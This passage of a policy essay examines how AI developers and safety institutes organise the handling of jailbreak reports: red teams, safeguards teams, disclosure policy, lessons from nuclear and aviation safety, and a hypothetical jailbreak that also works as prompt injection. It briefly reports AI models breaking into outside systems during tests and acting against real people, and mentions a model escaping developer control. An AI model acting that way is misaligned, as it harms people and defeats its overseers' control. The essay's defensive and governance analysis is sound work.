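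In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie thought the core mission continued under a new name.

On jailbreaks, the evidence favours MacKenzie. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested the company's classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 in May and Opus 4.1 in August, before and after the American change. After they found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. OpenAI's government testers worked on both kinds of problem. CyberScoop reports that researchers found a way to take over another user's agent, and that British testers examined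 the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. NIST, which houses CAISI, describes its staff's findings at both companies as security issues.

Carvao may still be right about other subjects. "Demonstrable" could exclude risks nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a future model escaping its developer's control.

Neither renaming made AISI responsible for fixing jailbreaks. It can find a jailbreak and recommend a repair, but the developer has to make the repair. AISI also cannot compel a company to let it test a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined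 to submit a model twice in a month. Governments that treat testing as a matter of national security have a reason to want to examine models first, even before an ally does.

### One red team at Microsoft

Microsoft uses one team to test for both kinds of failure. It formed its AI Red Team in 2018, at first mainly to look for security flaws. In a 2023 blog post, *Microsoft AI Red Team building future of safer AI*, the company said the team also tested for harmful content and considered ordinary users as well as malicious ones.

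*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how the team records each finding by system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user, and the impact may concern security or safety. Testers can therefore record intent and harm separately, without first deciding which kind of failure they have found.

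In one of the team's cases, testers examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, the kind of conversation at issue in the Raines' lawsuit. In another, they found that an outdated component in a video-processing application could let an attacker reach internal systems, a flaw that had little to do with the AI model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams start from what a system can do and where people use it. They found that attackers often succeed with simple methods, and that software can help red teams test more widely, but people still have to judge many of the harms. They distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking because a red team can discover kinds of harm that no existing benchmark measures. They do not expect AI systems ever to be fully secure, so they suggest raising the cost of an attack above what the attacker would gain. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the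 cost but not the gain.

The paper doesn't compare a joint team with separate teams, so it can't show that a joint team finds more. Joint testing also doesn't determine who handles outside reports. Microsoft's own testers look for jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave did not count Microsoft among the developers that offer a concrete way to report them.

### The division of work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

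Anthropic gives most jailbreak work to its Safeguards team. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that includes specialists in policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence (the study of how real attackers behave). Other staff work on alignment and on securing the company's systems. Some incidents need several of these groups. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic described its response as improving its "alignment and security efforts".

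OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams can pass reports to each other, and its investigators ban malicious accounts and publish reports on them. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and advises the company's leaders, who decide. This gives those leaders clear authority over the most severe risks, but the framework mainly guides model releases rather than the handling of each jailbreak report.

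Google introduced its AI Red Team in 2023 as a group closely aligned with its traditional security red teams. It said the group also drew on threat-intelligence staff, content-abuse testers in Trust and Safety, and attack research at Google DeepMind. Several departments therefore held knowledge about jailbreaks. In January 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers had tried publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini without success. If such reports reach engineers, they would help them decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

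These companies have published little about how their teams settle disagreements. Outsiders generally don't know who decides when one team wants a stricter classifier and another wants fewer wrongful refusals, or how long a report can wait between teams. OpenAI's account of how its teams missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in is a rare exception.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36 per cent provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

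### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Researchers who study older industries disagree about how closely to join safety and security work. Bieder and Pettersen Gould collected several views in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), an open-access volume. Leveson's chapter presents safety and security as two sides of the same coin, which fits her work on STPA-Sec. La Porte's chapter considers the difficulties of an organisation that must run a hazardous technology safely and now also prepare for attackers.

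One difficulty is trust. People who prevent accidents need their colleagues to admit mistakes, while people who prevent sabotage have to consider that a colleague might be the threat, as one was on Germanwings flight 9525. *Organizational contradictions between safety and security* (Pettersen and Bjørnskau, 2015) examines such tensions in civil aviation.

Safety and security measures can also conflict at nuclear plants. The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, discussed these conflicts in *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). For example, a barrier that delays intruders can also delay staff who need to reach equipment or leave the building in an emergency.

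Before changing its equipment, procedures or security arrangements, a US nuclear plant must assess whether the change could harm safety or security. If it finds a conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take measures to compensate. US rules do not require the plant to merge its safety and security departments.

AI companies could adopt a similar rule. Before engineers made a classifier stricter, they would have to ask the people who support defenders and distressed users which legitimate requests the change might block. The review would have to be much faster than at a nuclear plant, because developers sometimes need to change a classifier within hours.

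### Open reporting and secrecy

Safety specialists want many people to read about a failure so that others can avoid repeating it, while security specialists worry that a reader will use the information in an attack.

Aviation has a good system for the first purpose. NASA collects confidential reports from American pilots and others about mistakes and hazards, removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional, noncriminal violation if the person reports it within ten days. Publishing the reports is usually safe because an account of how a tired crew misread an instrument is of little use to a saboteur, but a detailed jailbreak report could help an attacker.

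AISI has had to balance sharing what it learns with protecting sensitive work. After AI agents in its own tests acted against real people, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and published an incident report in August 2026. It described its repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) so that others could learn from them. The repairs were tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and changes to how it designs tests. Three weeks later, it published a separate investigation of why the model Mythos 5 had behaved this way. But AISI said in its research agenda that it could not publish all its methods because the work was sensitive.

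The February 2025 safeguard principles offer a compromise in which developers show their evidence to trusted reviewers and possibly publish a redacted version. The difficulty is deciding who controls the redactions. At the hearing, Burnham proposed that developers be transparent about risks and report incidents rapidly. The MP Liam Byrne then complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

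A company can have a good reason to hide how a monitor works, since users who knew might be able to avoid it. But a redaction can also hide that the monitor works badly, and readers can't tell which is the case. Evaluators who have seen the full evidence could say publicly whether the redacted parts would change a reader's conclusion.

Bounty programmes need similar preparation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI said that programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned, according to Professional Security, that companies might mishandle the reports if they have not prepared for them, which includes deciding which team will act on a report.

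### Three ways to handle the same report

Suppose a researcher tells a company about a wording that gets its coding agent to write prohibited attack code. One customer has already used the wording to attack a real business, so the company may have to report an incident to a regulator. The same wording also works as a prompt injection when someone hides it in a web page. Nobody at the company knows either of these facts yet.

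**Separate teams with a handover.** The security team reads the report, sees no sign of leaked customer data, and passes it to the safeguards team on Wednesday. The safeguards engineers retrain the classifier by Friday and close the case. They assume the security team has checked for other attacks, while the security team assumes the problem now belongs to safeguards, so nobody searches the logs or tests whether the same wording works when placed in a web page.

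This arrangement lets specialists concentrate on what they know and limits how many people see a dangerous prompt. A second team may also notice something the first missed. But information can be lost at each handover. It was lost in a different way at the Saudi plant in June 2017, when nobody brought in security specialists. If a report needs four handovers and each one works 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the first team responsible until the second has accepted the report and confirmed which checks remain.

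AISI has something close to one merged team. In March 2025 it was recruiting for a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse and for Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control. *Expression of Interest*, a later AISI recruitment notice, describes a single Red Team whose alignment, misuse and control sub-teams share methods and tools. AISI now lists its research on jailbreaks and on misaligned models under that team's name.

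If the company had a merged team, a specialist in agents might try the wording in a web page on Monday afternoon while a colleague searched the logs, and the team would probably discover both missing facts within a day. But AISI tests other organisations' models, while the company's team would also have to repair its own product and keep it useful. If most of the team thought mainly about attackers, they might make the classifier so strict that it blocked a hospital's engineers.

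Merging also gives more people access to working jailbreaks, although the company could restrict the most dangerous files. A merged team has one set of priorities, so if its managers drop a subject, as the British government did with bias at AISI, no other team may be ready to take it up.

A lab can keep its specialists in separate teams and make one named manager, the risk owner, responsible for a jailbreak report until every part of the problem has been addressed. The manager asks the security team to test for prompt injection, threat-intelligence staff to search the logs, the safeguards team to prepare a fix, and lawyers to check the reporting deadlines.

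On Tuesday the company searches its logs and finds the attack on the business. It bans the account, warns the victim and begins preparing any report the law requires. By Thursday the safeguards team has a new classifier and an estimate of how many harmless requests it will block. The manager can accept those blocked requests or first arrange separate access for vetted defenders. The case stays open after the classifier goes live because the prompt injection needs a separate fix.

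The manager could fall behind if the company receives hundreds of reports a week. A manager who is also responsible for sales might be tempted to call a serious jailbreak minor, and one who knows little about security might close a case too early. The company could give the manager only severe reports, appoint a deputy, and let any specialist team appeal a decision to someone outside the product department.

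Nobody has compared the three arrangements at AI companies. For severe jailbreaks, a single risk owner seems best, because someone has to combine what the teams know and decide between their competing demands. The company could use an ordinary handover for less serious reports, such as one about its chatbot swearing.
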